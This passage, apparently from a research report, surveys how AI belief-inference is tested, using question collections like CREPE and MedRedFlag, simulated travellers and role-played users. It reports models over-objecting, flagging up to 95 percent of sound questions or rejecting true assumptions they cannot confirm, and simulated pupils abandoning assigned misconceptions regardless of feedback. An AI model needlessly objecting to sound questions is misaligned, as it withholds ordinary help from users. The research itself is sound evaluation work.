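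The main limit of planted beliefs as a test is that they tend to be new, simple and unimportant to the person who holds them, who has usually just read them in a set of instructions. A traveller who has caught the 9:10 every week for a year has a habit built around the old timetable, and probably other beliefs that depend on it. Someone with a mistaken idea about her own illness may have held it for decades and have strong feelings about it. A system that does very well with swapped markers could still do badly with beliefs like these.

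The setting is also narrow, since researchers plant these errors in games. Kolb and colleagues, whose own method assumes that people perceive everything in view, write that nobody has yet collected people's answers about what they are aware of in a representative home or workplace. Until someone does, an assessor can't say how closely the planted errors resemble the ones people make in those places.

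## Collecting false assumptions from real users' questions

People often write down mistaken beliefs that no researcher planted. A traveller who asks "Where can I get coffee when the 9:10 gets in at 10:50?", for example, states the old arrival time while asking about coffee. Researchers have collected thousands of questions with mistakes like this, mainly to test whether language models correct them.

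The questions in these collections come from people who had their own reasons for asking, and no researcher influenced their beliefs by studying them. The collections therefore seem well suited to checking whether a machine has correctly attributed a false belief. But they record what someone other than the asker decided each question assumes, which may not be what the asker believed.

### Assumptions inside questions

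A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted without asserting. "Why did the 9:10 train leave early yesterday?" presupposes that the train left early, and anyone who replies with a reason accepts that it did. If the train left on time, the presupposition is false and the helpful reply is to say so. "Did the 9:10 train leave early yesterday?" doesn't presuppose this, because the answer can be no. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Won't Get Fooled Again* between "How many eyes does the sun have?", which assumes that the sun has eyes, and "Does the sun have eyes?"

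Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, define a presupposition as a condition that a speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to take as given. On this definition, it seems easy to infer a belief from a question, since someone who expects others to agree that the train left early presumably thinks so herself. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, make that inference when they write that presuppositions "encode a user's underlying belief".

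### How Yu and colleagues built CREPE

CREPE is a collection of questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Yu and colleagues wanted questions that people had really asked, because they thought invented ones would be quite different. They built the collection in five steps.

1. They selected questions whose posts and replies had enough upvotes, and removed those with toxic language.
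2. For each question, they took the reply with the most upvotes.
3. Annotators threw out questions that were subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience.
4. Two annotators separately judged whether the reply showed that the asker had assumed something false. If they disagreed, a third broke the tie.
5. If the answer was yes, the annotators wrote down the assumption and its correction.

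One user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The top reply explained that current isn't stored at all, so the annotators recorded the false presupposition "Current is stored in power plants." The collection has 8,466 labelled questions, and the annotators recorded false presuppositions in about a quarter of them.

The asker takes no further part after posting the question. A stranger replies, other strangers vote for the reply, and paid annotators infer from the reply what the asker assumed. The annotators' instructions were to treat the reply as correct. According to a worked example in those instructions, someone who asks how pi is programmed into calculators must assume that calculators hold the whole number, "since otherwise they won't ask this question".

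Yu and colleagues recognised that they needed some assurance that askers had made the assumptions attributed to them. They argue that if a reply correcting an assumption gets the most votes, the forum's users, who share the asker's background, probably agree that the asker made it. But people can vote for a reply because it explains the physics well, without having any view on what the asker thought.

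One of their own examples shows how this can go wrong. Someone asked why flight tracks always make big arcs instead of a straight line to the destination, and the reply explained that a flat map distorts the shortest path over a round earth. The recorded false assumption is "Airplane flight tracks are arcs." But the tracks do look like arcs on a flat map, and the asker may have meant only that. If the asker had a false belief, a more likely one is that a straight line on the map would be a shorter route.

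### What people could tell without the reply

Yu and colleagues also tested how well people could reproduce the labels. They gave two workers 186 questions with the top reply and 186 without it. When workers didn't have the reply, they could search the web, except for Reddit and a similar site. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Always answering "no false presupposition" would score 42.9.

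The workers scored 85.1 with the reply and 70.9 without it. Part of this gap is about facts, since the reply also tells them whether the assumption is true. To find out more, Yu and colleagues sorted 44 of the errors that people made without the reply:

| Reason for the error | Share of 44 errors |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous | 34% |
| Sources on the web disagreed | 23% |
| The worker didn't find the evidence | 11% |
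| The worker chose the wrong label | 11% |
| The answer key was wrong | 11% |
| It was debatable whether the false assumption mattered | 9% |

The ambiguous cases are the most relevant to belief. Someone asked why hydrogen is common on Earth and helium rare. The asker was mistaken if they meant hydrogen gas, which is very rare here, but not if they meant hydrogen atoms, which are in all water. Another person asked why some paintings that look like "paint scratches" count as masterpieces. Yu and colleagues say it is debatable whether this person assumed that only technical skill makes a masterpiece. In such cases the answer key followed the top reply, although the person who wrote it had no more access to the asker's mind than the workers did.

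In a sample of 50 labelled questions, 44 percent of the labels concerned an assumed property of something or an assumed connection between facts. Yu and colleagues call both kinds very implicit and say the first "may be deniable". They accept both, reasoning that the person would not otherwise have asked the question.

### Presupposing something without believing it

People who ask sincere questions probably believe what their questions assume in most cases. Someone who asks how power plants store current most likely thinks that the plants store it. But people can also ask questions that assume things they don't believe, and the wording doesn't always show this.

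The clearest proof that people can ask a question without believing its premise is FalseQA. Hu and colleagues had 20 annotators invent questions with obviously false premises, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", explain what was wrong with each premise, and edit the question to make the premise true. This produced 2,365 pairs of questions. A system that attributed the false belief to the writer of each false-premise question would be wrong every time. Real users also write such questions to test whether an assistant will catch the mistake.

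People also ask questions on behalf of others. A secretary might type her manager's question about the 10:50 arrival without having any view on when the train arrives. Other people borrow the wording of their questions. One question in CREPE is why 78 percent of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, a figure that had appeared in the news. The person who asked may have repeated it without wondering whether it was right.

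Requests for writing are even harder to interpret. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models on about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims, and asked about each one in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They treat the demand as presupposing the claim most strongly, but a student preparing for a debate might make the same demand about a claim she rejects. A language model also wrote the requests for about 11,000 of the claims, so those requests don't reflect any real user's belief.

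Doubt may be the most common complication on a forum where people go to have things explained. One asker in CREPE writes, "If there's an equal and opposite reaction for everything, how does any action happen?" and adds, "Isn't it balanced out by the opposite reaction?" Yu and colleagues record the assumption that both forces act on the same object. But the asker obviously knows that things move, and has noticed that Newton's law, as they understand it, seems to rule this out. They may believe that both forces act on the same object, they may never have considered what each force acts on, which would be ignorance, or they may already suspect that this assumption is wrong.

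Even when the asker is clearly mistaken, the question may not reveal which mistake they made. Yu and colleagues also examined a collection of questions that language-technology researchers asked about scientific papers. One researcher asked why a paper had not used transformers, a type of neural network. The paper had used BERT, which is a transformer. Yu and colleagues comment that the asker either missed the use of BERT or did not know that BERT is a transformer. An assistant would have to correct these two mistakes differently.

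People can also have a false belief and ask a question that doesn't presuppose it. A traveller who is 95 percent sure of the old arrival time might still ask "Does the 9:10 get in before eleven?" to be safe. An assessor who assumed that the three-quarters of CREPE questions without a false presupposition came from people without false beliefs would therefore count some correct attributions as false alarms.

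CREPE is still a reasonable test of whether a system can correct errors in questions, which is what Yu and colleagues built it for. If someone asks a question that assumes power plants store current, telling them that they don't is helpful whether the person believed the assumption or only suspected it was true. The difference between believing and suspecting matters once a system states, records or acts on a claim about what the person believes.

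### Search queries

Another well-known collection, (QA)², comes from search queries. According to *I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), its makers sent question words such as "when" and "who" to Google's autocomplete service and kept the completions it suggested. Crowdworkers then looked for relevant web pages and checked whether the questions contained mistaken assumptions.

One entry is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton". The ship was built in Belfast and sailed from Southampton. The query could come from someone who thinks it was built in Southampton, or from someone who vaguely remembers that the city had some connection to the ship and wants to check. An assessor can't ask which is true, because there is no identifiable person behind an autocomplete suggestion.

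### Patients' questions and doctors' replies

In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied longer and more personal questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. They looked for redirection, where a clinician answers a different question because the one the patient asked rests on a false or unsafe assumption.

They started with 33,090 pairs of posts and replies. For each pair, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, summarised the question the patient had asked and the question the clinician seemed to be answering. If the two differed substantially, it marked the pair as a redirection and listed the misconceptions the clinician had corrected. After further filtering, 1,103 cases remained.

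Physicians on the team checked samples of the results. Of 300 pairs that GPT-5 had marked, seven did not belong in the collection, so nearly all of the 1,103 cases are probably real redirections. Of 60 pairs that it had not marked, one contained a redirection, which is weaker evidence that GPT-5 found most of them. If it missed one in 60 of the roughly 32,000 unmarked pairs, it missed over 500 redirections and found only about two-thirds of the total, though a single miss is too little data for a reliable estimate.

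Neither check tested what the patients believed, because the physicians read the same posts and replies as GPT-5 and nobody asked the patients. A clinician's reply is also uncertain evidence of what a patient believes, since doctors often misjudge what their patients think, even right after seeing them. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can be wrong and that some of the original replies may have been imperfect.

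Clinicians also redirect patients who may not hold a false belief. Some patients ask for a prognosis that they may already suspect nobody can give. In an example that Sambara and colleagues wrote to resemble the real posts, someone finds a small bump under an armpit, says "I'm terrified", and asks about the best treatments for lymphoma. The question presupposes lymphoma, but a person can be terrified of having cancer without believing they have it. In another, a woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. She may wrongly believe this is safe to do at home, or she may never have heard that diabetes makes foot injuries dangerous.

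Sambara and colleagues then gave 100 of the patients' questions to five language models. They measured how often each model corrected at least one of the listed assumptions, and how often it still gave the advice the clinician had avoided giving. They repeated the test with the false assumptions listed in the prompt.

| Model | Corrected an assumption | Still gave the advice | Still gave it when told the assumptions |
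|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

These are not the newest models, but the last column is useful for designing tests. When Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was told the false assumptions, it corrected at least one in 99 of the 100 cases but still gave the advice in 33. So a reply that goes along with a false assumption doesn't show that the model failed to notice it. To find out what a system infers about the patient, an assessor should ask it directly and score its reply to the patient separately.

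GPT-5 also judged the replies, including its own. Its verdicts matched those of two physicians 93 percent of the time, and the researchers found no major differences when Claude Opus 4.5 did the judging. But GPT-5 also produced the list of misconceptions it judged against, so if it misread a clinician's reply, the error could have affected both the list and the score.

### How common false presuppositions are

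Estimates of how many questions contain a false presupposition vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. For instance, another team used the same Reddit forum as Yu and colleagues but got 10 percent, because they did not count replies that only partly rejected an assumption.

Zhao and colleagues describe BanditQA, a collection of questions that people wrote out of curiosity after reading Wikipedia passages. Later checks found "presupposition errors" in over 30 percent of the questions, but the term covers both assumptions that the passage contradicts and those it doesn't confirm. When a person rewrote 100 questions with such errors, only 17 of these contradicted the document. One of the others asked how many children the novelist Toni Morrison had, which doesn't express a false belief.

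Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, give the most useful estimate of how often users' questions to AI assistants contain false presuppositions. They took messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and labelled them until they had 100 usable questions. About 13 percent had a false presupposition.

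| Questions | Share with a false presupposition | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE | 26% | The top reply rejects an assumption wholly or in part |
| Same forum, another team | 10% | Partial rejections left out |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | Under 5% | Yu and colleagues' definition, after heavy filtering |
| BanditQA | Over 30% | The passage contradicts or doesn't confirm an assumption |
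| WildChat | About 13% | The annotators' own judgement |

The WildChat sample had only 100 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent. Wang and colleagues also discarded questions they couldn't label, such as those that needed expert knowledge, and users may be more likely to be wrong about the subjects of those questions.

A second annotator checked each question and agreed with the first on 85 percent. They disagreed on the other 15 percent, which is more than the share of questions with false presuppositions, about 13 percent. If both annotators labeled 13 percent of the questions as having false presuppositions, they would agree on 77 percent by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only 0.34.

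All of these figures describe questions, so the table doesn't give a base rate for false beliefs among users. The share of users who hold a false belief relevant to their question could be lower, because some don't believe what their question assumes, or higher, because some false beliefs don't show in the wording.

### Catching more false assumptions and rejecting more true ones

Many tests in this field consist largely or entirely of questions with false presuppositions, so a system can do well by objecting to everything. Wang and colleagues therefore tested several methods on questions with true presuppositions as well as questions with false ones, using four question collections and models from five families. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false presuppositions also objected to more true ones.

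The table gives some results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answering without web search or other reference material. Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote and physicians checked. Each figure is the percentage of answers that got the top score, given for clearly correcting a false assumption or, if the question had none, for answering normally.

| Method | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, sound | CREPE, false | CREPE, sound |
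|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer the question | 29 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 50 | 96 | 81 | 86 |
| Instructions tuned on false ones only | 97 | 21 | 81 | 78 |
| First decide whether there is a false assumption | 92 | 5 | 81 | 37 |

An assessor who looked only at the first column would choose one of the last two methods. Both correct over 90 percent of the false assumptions about cancer, but one treats only 21 percent of sound questions normally and the other only 5 percent. The share of sound questions mishandled varies a good deal, though. On CREPE, tuning the instructions on both kinds of question raised corrections from 70 to 81 percent and lowered normal answers to sound questions from 100 to 86 percent.

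Gemini 3 Flash also did the scoring. Wang and colleagues compared its scores with those of three graduate students on three of the four collections, and it did at least as well. They left out the fourth, Cancer-Myth, because checking its answers takes medical expertise, so its scores are less certain.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. They gave the models individual assumptions and asked whether each was true. The models tended to reject any they couldn't confirm. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 percent of the false assumptions but accepted only 33 percent of the true ones. With web search, the figures were similar, at 96 and 31 percent. On Syn-QA², a set of questions built from a database of facts, the model rejected 92 percent of the false assumptions and accepted 74 percent of the true ones.

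The 33 percent may make the model look worse than it was. Wang and colleagues counted an assumption as true if it came from a question that Cancer-Myth labelled as sound, and did not check the assumption separately. One such assumption was that ending a pregnancy is recommended as part of breast cancer treatment. In the question, a doctor had recommended this to one patient, but a fact-checker could reasonably reject it as a general statement. Syn-QA² is probably the fairer test, and the model still rejected about a quarter of the true assumptions there.

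An assistant that is wrong about the facts can wrongly attribute a false belief to a person. If it wrongly concludes that the 9:10 no longer arrives before eleven, for example, it may attribute a false belief to a traveller who has the right time. Such errors can be frequent if most users are right. When Wang and colleagues weighted the scores on the assumption that 13 percent of questions have a false presupposition, simply answering scored best. That ranking gives equal weight to missed corrections and needless objections, but they may not be equally bad when someone's health is at stake.

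### Asking the people who asked

To find out how often a false presupposition reflects a false belief, researchers would have to ask the people who wrote the questions. It is too late to do this with CREPE, whose questions date from 2011 to 2019. The askers have probably read the replies, and few would remember what they thought beforehand.

A company that runs an assistant could check what users believe when they ask new questions. It would get users' consent in advance, pick some of their questions at random, and briefly hold back the answer. The user who asked about Newton's law might first see an open question, such as "When you push a wall and it pushes back, what does each push act on?" She would then rate how likely several statements are to be true, only one of which is the assumption that an annotator might attribute to her. She could also answer that she hadn't thought about it.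 Finally, she would say whether she asked out of curiosity, for somebody else, to test the assistant, or because she had read something and wondered whether it was true.

A language model would have to draft these statements within seconds, so researchers should check a sample of them. They should also include questions that seem sound, so that people can't take being asked as a sign that they've made a mistake, and so that the study can find false beliefs that don't show in a question's wording.

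Annotators would label the same questions without seeing the users' answers, some of them with the assistant's reply and some without. The researchers could then report how many users whose question was labelled as having a false presupposition believed it, and how many users with a sound question held a relevant false belief. The existing collections can't provide either figure. If 13 percent of questions have a false presupposition, the researchers would need about 1,540 questions to get 200 that do. If 70 percent of the users who asked those 200 believed the presupposition, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

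Recording what users do after they see the answer would also help. Sambara and colleagues suggest studying how patients respond to redirection. Someone who replies "Yes, I meant hydrogen atoms" has shown that a correction about hydrogen gas didn't address what they meant. On Reddit, some askers respond under the top reply, so researchers could collect such comments easily. But people who respond are not a random sample, and they have already read the correction.

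A small study could start with a setup like BanditQA's. Participants were already writing questions for researchers, who could have asked each of them right afterward what they believed.

The closest precedent among the studies discussed so far is by Joseph and colleagues, who compared people's tweets with those same people's survey answers. But they studied opinions rather than the factual assumptions in questions.

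## Testing on simulated agents whose beliefs are known

The people who asked the questions in CREPE can no longer tell anyone what they believed at the time. A simulated agent, a program that stands in for the target, avoids this problem because its designer sets or records its beliefs. An assessor can create 10,000 simulated travellers, give 500 of them the old timetable, and look up what each one believes at any moment. Looking up a belief doesn't change it, whereas asking a real traveller about the timetable might prompt them to check it.

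Where the label comes from depends on the kind of program.

- A planner stores its beliefs as data, such as a probability for each possible arrival time, and consults them when it chooses an action. The assessor copies the label from the program's memory.
- A scripted character exists only in a story. The author states rules, for example that people go on believing what they last saw, and works out the character's beliefs from them.
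- A role-played user is a language model with instructions to act like someone who has a particular misconception. The label is the misconception in the instructions.

A planner's label is the most reliable, because the stored belief produces the behaviour. A role-played user's label records only the model's instructions, which it may not follow.

### Agents that can miss a change

*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) presents a system built in Minecraft that gives each agent its own copy of the world. The program updates each copy only with what its agent sees. If Anne moves a diamond from the left box to the right one while Sally is behind a wall, Sally's copy still has it in the left box. Copies can contain further copies, which represent what one agent thinks another believes.

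In one version of the scene, Sally can see Anne move the diamond, but a third agent, the observer, can't see where Sally went. The observer's copy of Sally's beliefs still has the diamond on the left, so the system predicts that she will open the left box. This is reasonable given what the observer saw, but it attributes a false belief to Sally that she doesn't have. We would have to ask a real person to discover this error, but in the simulation anyone can compare Sally's own beliefs with the observer's copy.

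Even these labels need checking. In a second scene, an ice-cream seller tells John and Mary that he will stay at location A, then tells each of them separately that he is moving to B. John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move, so he should expect her to go to A. Sagara and colleagues report B and call it the expected answer, probably because of a slip in the write-up.

Some simulated agents have no belief that can be copied from their memory. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that had learned by trial and error to collect objects on a grid. Each agent preferred one of four objects but had to reach a marked square first, and it could see only the squares around it. When it reached the marked square, the four objects had a 10 percent chance of changing places. If they moved while out of view, the agent headed for where it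 had last seen its favourite.

The researchers trained another network, ToMnet, to observe such agents and predict what they would do. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including swaps that the agents missed. After training on 40 agents, it predicted fairly well how 40 new ones would behave. It predicted that they would react to nearby swaps and mostly ignore distant ones, though it overestimated the effect of the distant ones. The results were similar when the training examples contained no swaps.

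To get labels for beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to report a probability for each object's location at every step. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the reports don't cause the agents' actions, since both are separate outputs of the same internal state. A report could therefore differ from whatever guides the agent's movements, much as Ben can say that the bridge is closed and still drive towards it. These labels are more like elicited beliefs than a planner's stored ones. The researchers also acknowledge that their method assumes access to the agents' beliefs during training, and that this assumption doesn't hold in the real world.

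### Recovering a belief that the tester put there

The standard use of a planner is a parameter-recovery test. The tester chooses a belief, uses the planner to generate behaviour from it, has the method infer the belief from that behaviour alone, and measures the error. Reddy and colleagues did this with artificial players before they studied people playing Lunar Lander.

Suppose that a simulated traveller has an 11:00 meeting every morning. The 8:10 train is certain to get her there on time, which is worth 40 to her. The 9:10 gives her an extra hour in bed, worth 10. If *p* is her confidence that the 9:10 arrives before eleven, the 8:10 is worth 40 and the 9:10 is worth 10 + 40*p*. She chooses by the softmax rule that BToM models use, with β at 0.2, so

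Pr(9:10) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × (40*p* − 30)))

If the simulated agent is 80 percent confident, she books the 9:10 on 60 percent of mornings. The tester resets her belief each day so that she never learns from being late.

The method knows the rule, β and what she wants. It sees only *f*, the share of mornings on which she books the 9:10, and solves the equation for her confidence:

*p* = (6 + ln(*f* / (1 − *f*))) / 8

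When *f* is 0.60, this gives the correct value, 0.80. In a real run *f* varies by chance, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.06 after 20 mornings and 0.02 after 200. The test shows that the method works on this traveller and how much data it needs.

Now the tester changes the simulated traveller. She is 95 percent sure that the 9:10 arrives too late, but on 60 percent of mornings she books it out of habit, without thinking about the time. On the other mornings she chooses as before.

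| Simulated traveller | Her real confidence that the 9:10 arrives before eleven | Mornings on the 9:10 | Confidence the method infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always weighs it up, fairly sure of the old time | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Always weighs it up, knows the new time | 5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Knows the new time, often books from habit | 5% | 60% | 80% |

The method can't represent habit, so it wrongly attributes a false belief to the third traveller. More data makes the error worse, because after 200 mornings the method is confident in it.

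Adding habit to the method doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the first and third travellers book the 9:10 equally often. But the tester can use the simulation to look for circumstances in which they behave differently. If arriving on time is worth 200 instead of 40, the first traveller almost stops booking the 9:10, because a one-in-five risk of being late is now too high. The third still books it on 60 percent of mornings. A study of real travellers should therefore include some days when arriving on time matters a great deal.

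Forgetting can produce a different error. Suppose that a traveller read about the new arrival time but has forgotten it and now has no idea when the train arrives, which we can represent as 50 percent confidence. On an ordinary day, she books the 9:10 with probability 0.12. Say she does so, and the method assumes that people remember everything they read. It takes her to know the new time, and someone who knows it would make this booking with a probability of only 0.0037. So the method looks for another explanation. If it allows a 5 percent chance that she wrongly thinks the meeting has moved to noon, in which case she would book the 9:10 with probability 0.88, then Bayes' rule gives

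(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.0037) = 0.93

The method now assigns a 93 percent probability to her being wrong about the meeting, but she knows that it starts at eleven. She doesn't know about the train, but she holds no false belief about it.

### Stories in which stated rules decide the answer

Many tests for language models have answer keys that assume the characters have perfect memory. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested six models on household chores in a simulated home and on scheduling meetings. In both, some characters miss changes that others know about. The scheduling prompt includes the rules that everyone remembers earlier information accurately and that "without new information, prior judgments persist". The household rules add that what a character sees overrides a conflicting message, and that a character who searches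 for an object without finding it no longer has a belief about where it is, unless another source has told them. A program replays the events under these rules to produce the labels.

Such labels can't be disputed, but most don't concern false beliefs. Of the 2,852 belief labels in the household tasks, only 247 are for outdated beliefs. The rest are for beliefs that are still correct or for characters who don't know. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got 60 percent of all the labels right but only 7 percent of the outdated ones. Claude Opus 5.5 got 71 and 64 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99 and 94 percent.

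In the scheduling tasks with private messages, a program that assumed everyone knew the real calendars would get 98.5 percent of the individual entries right and every outdated one wrong. Scoring people's plans doesn't reliably expose this mistake. Yin and colleagues found that in 466 of 485 cases, the best plan for the real calendars was also the best plan given what the character believed, so only the other 19 tested whether a model had taken the character's perspective.

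A solver can also do well because its designers gave it the same rules that the answer key follows. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, had language models turn each story into a record of who saw and heard what, then applied rules such as the rule that only changes a person observes can alter that person's beliefs. Across five collections of theory-of-mind questions, this raised the average score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, from 73 to 96 percent. This is a real improvement in applying the rules consistently, but a system that applies them perfectly will still record a real traveller as knowing what she read after she has forgotten it.

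Some story labels come from a language model rather than from rules. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list everything that the characters in 895 short stories believe, including what they believe about each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, which contain 22,343 statements. The researchers chose it because it came closest to human annotators on 21 other stories, with an F1 of 73 out of 100 for finding the beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the tested models, scored 62 on the full collection.

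Those scores depend heavily on which models wrote the reference answers and did the marking. When Bawatneh and colleagues used answers by Mistral-Large instead, scores rose by 2 to 7 points and the top two models changed places. When they kept the original answers but used a different model to judge which statements matched, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. Like a score against human ratings, a score against these labels measures agreement with an observer.

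### Giving the assistant the right answer

With simulated users, researchers can also tell an assistant exactly what the user believes and see whether it gives better help, which would be very hard to do with people. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Words* with SynchToM, a collection of 390 simulated users covering software engineering, education, cultural matters such as cooking, and personal preferences.

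For each user, a language model wrote a problem, its real cause, a mistaken theory and a request based on that theory. One user mistakes a jar of sesame paste for soup concentrate and wants to dissolve it in a pot of boiling water to make hot-pot stock. A model then wrote ten turns of the user's actions and their results. The instructions required every action to follow from the mistaken theory, and required the user to respond to failure by trying harder instead of changing their mind. The user with the sesame paste applies more heat, stirs, and adds soy sauce.

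The table shows how well Gemini 3 Pro solved the users' problems before it had seen any of these actions. Another language model used a checklist to score each solution out of 100. In the last column, Gemini received the belief and background of a different user.

| Area | No information about the user's belief | True belief supplied | Another user's belief and background supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
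| Preferences | 40 | 41 | 26 |
| Culture | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Software | 37 | 41 | 30 |
| Education | 57 | 66 | 46 |

Giving this model the person's actual belief improved its performance in all four areas, while giving it someone else's belief hurt its performance. But with MiniMax-M2.1, the actual belief slightly lowered the scores for preferences and software. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 30 of 40 chores when given the correct beliefs, up from 22, but Claude Opus 5.5 completed 37, down from 38. A system also has to be able to use the beliefs it identifies. In the scheduling tasks, Claude identified all 455 characters' beliefs correctly but found the best plan for only 309 of them.

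Part of the gain in SynchToM may come from its design. Every user is mistaken about the cause of the problem, so anyone who learns the user's theory can rule out one answer. For the same reason, the collection can't show how often a system would attribute a false belief to someone who has none.

The researchers' quality check also makes the test easier. A language model scored each case partly on whether the user's actions point to only one belief, and the researchers had low-scoring cases rewritten or dropped. A case in which the user simply types "the 9:10" would probably have scored low because too many beliefs fit the request, even though an assistant is most likely to be wrong about such users.

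### Keeping to an assigned misconception

SynchToM's users appear only in finished transcripts. A language model that plays a user in a live conversation may stop playing the part. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with school mathematics. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one gets 63 for 82 − 25, instead of 57. Feedback about borrowing from the tens column addresses that mistake, unlike feedback about some other mistake or just "that's not correct".

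The researchers told seven models to play a pupil who had given a wrong answer, and measured how often each switched to the right one after each kind of feedback. Their score is

*F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*ᵍ)

where *F*ₜ is the share of correct answers after feedback on the real mistake, *F*ₘ after feedback on a different mistake, and *F*ᵍ after a bare statement that the answer is wrong. A pupil who responds only to the relevant feedback would score 1. All seven models scored between 0 and 0.14. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself 96, 94 and 93 percent of the time, so the content of the feedback hardly mattered.

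These models had a harder task than most role-played users, because their instructions gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it. The test also included no real pupils, some of whom might find their mistake after hearing only that the answer is wrong. Still, a model that reaches the right answer after feedback on the wrong problem is probably using its own knowledge to solve the sum. Extra training raised one small model's score by 0.56, so training can at least partly fix this fault.

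Describing a misconception in a simulated pupil's instructions doesn't always stop the pupil from showing knowledge it isn't supposed to have. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils whose instructions described their misconceptions in detail. It includes only conversations in which the pupil departed from its instructions at least once, so it can't show how common such departures are. In the subtraction lesson, 67 percent of the departures involved knowledge or methods that the pupil wasn't supposed to have.

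The researchers then asked several models the same questions again. When GPT-5.3-chat received only the teacher's question about subtraction, it departed from its instructions 62 percent of the time. When it also received the earlier conversation in some form, it did so 70 to 90 percent of the time. In a science lesson, the rate rose from 22 percent to between 33 and 47 percent. Testing with single questions would therefore make a simulated user look more reliable than it is in conversation.

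A validation study can go wrong if the label for a belief goes out of date, as can happen when a player in the search-and-rescue game adopts her teammates' meanings for the markers. A model told to believe that the train arrives at 10:50 might say in its fourth message that the train will be late. A conversation with a model, unlike one with a person, can be copied, so at each turn the assessor can guard against this by asking a copy when the train arrives, then continuing the original without the question.

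*HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes a system that predicts what a particular learner will do next instead of role-playing the learner. On three sets of real pupils' answers, the spread of scores among its simulated pupils was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than that of the best role-playing system.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and human users in conversation as scarce, but larger ones have appeared since. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. They combined six measures of behaviour, task results and feedback into a score out of 100 for resemblance to people. Groups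 of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did worst on communication style, scoring 45 compared with 87 for people.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly adjusted, whereas people would have objected. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave it better reviews than people did.

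A simulator probably reveals a misconception more openly than a person would, though Zhou and colleagues didn't measure this because they didn't give their customers false beliefs. A model that volunteers every detail in its first message may also say "I'll take the 9:10, since it gets in at 10:50", which would make a mistake about the arrival time easy for an observer to spot. Real travellers seldom mention the arrival time because they take it for granted. The human customers in the study were following a script, so the gap between simulators and people with problems of their own could be larger than the one in this study.

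*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. Simulation made the assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the results. The simulated shoppers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

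A more capable or specialised model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person. The four models in Zhou and colleagues' study that were specially trained to imitate people scored between 47 and 67. Training simulated users on real conversations can still make a test more demanding. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when Naous and colleagues tested them with such users.

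### From simulated travellers to real ones

A recovery test takes little effort and is worth running first. If a method can't recover beliefs from simulated travellers who behave exactly as it assumes, there is little reason to try it on people. If it can, it will work on people to the extent that they choose, remember and pay attention as the travellers do. The simulation can't show whether people do this, because its designer decided how the travellers behave.

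Simulation can show how much a wrong assumption would matter. The traveller who knew the new time booked the 9:10 from habit on 60 percent of mornings. If that rate is cut to 10 percent, the method still infers that she is 48 percent confident in the old time, when her real confidence is 5 percent. If the rate is 50 percent, the estimate reaches 75 percent, which LaBToM counts as belief. So the assessor needs to know how often real travellers book from habit, which only a study of them can show. Until then, the error in the recovery test applies only to the simulated travellers and shouldn't be reported as the system's accuracy on users.

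## Designing and scoring a validation study

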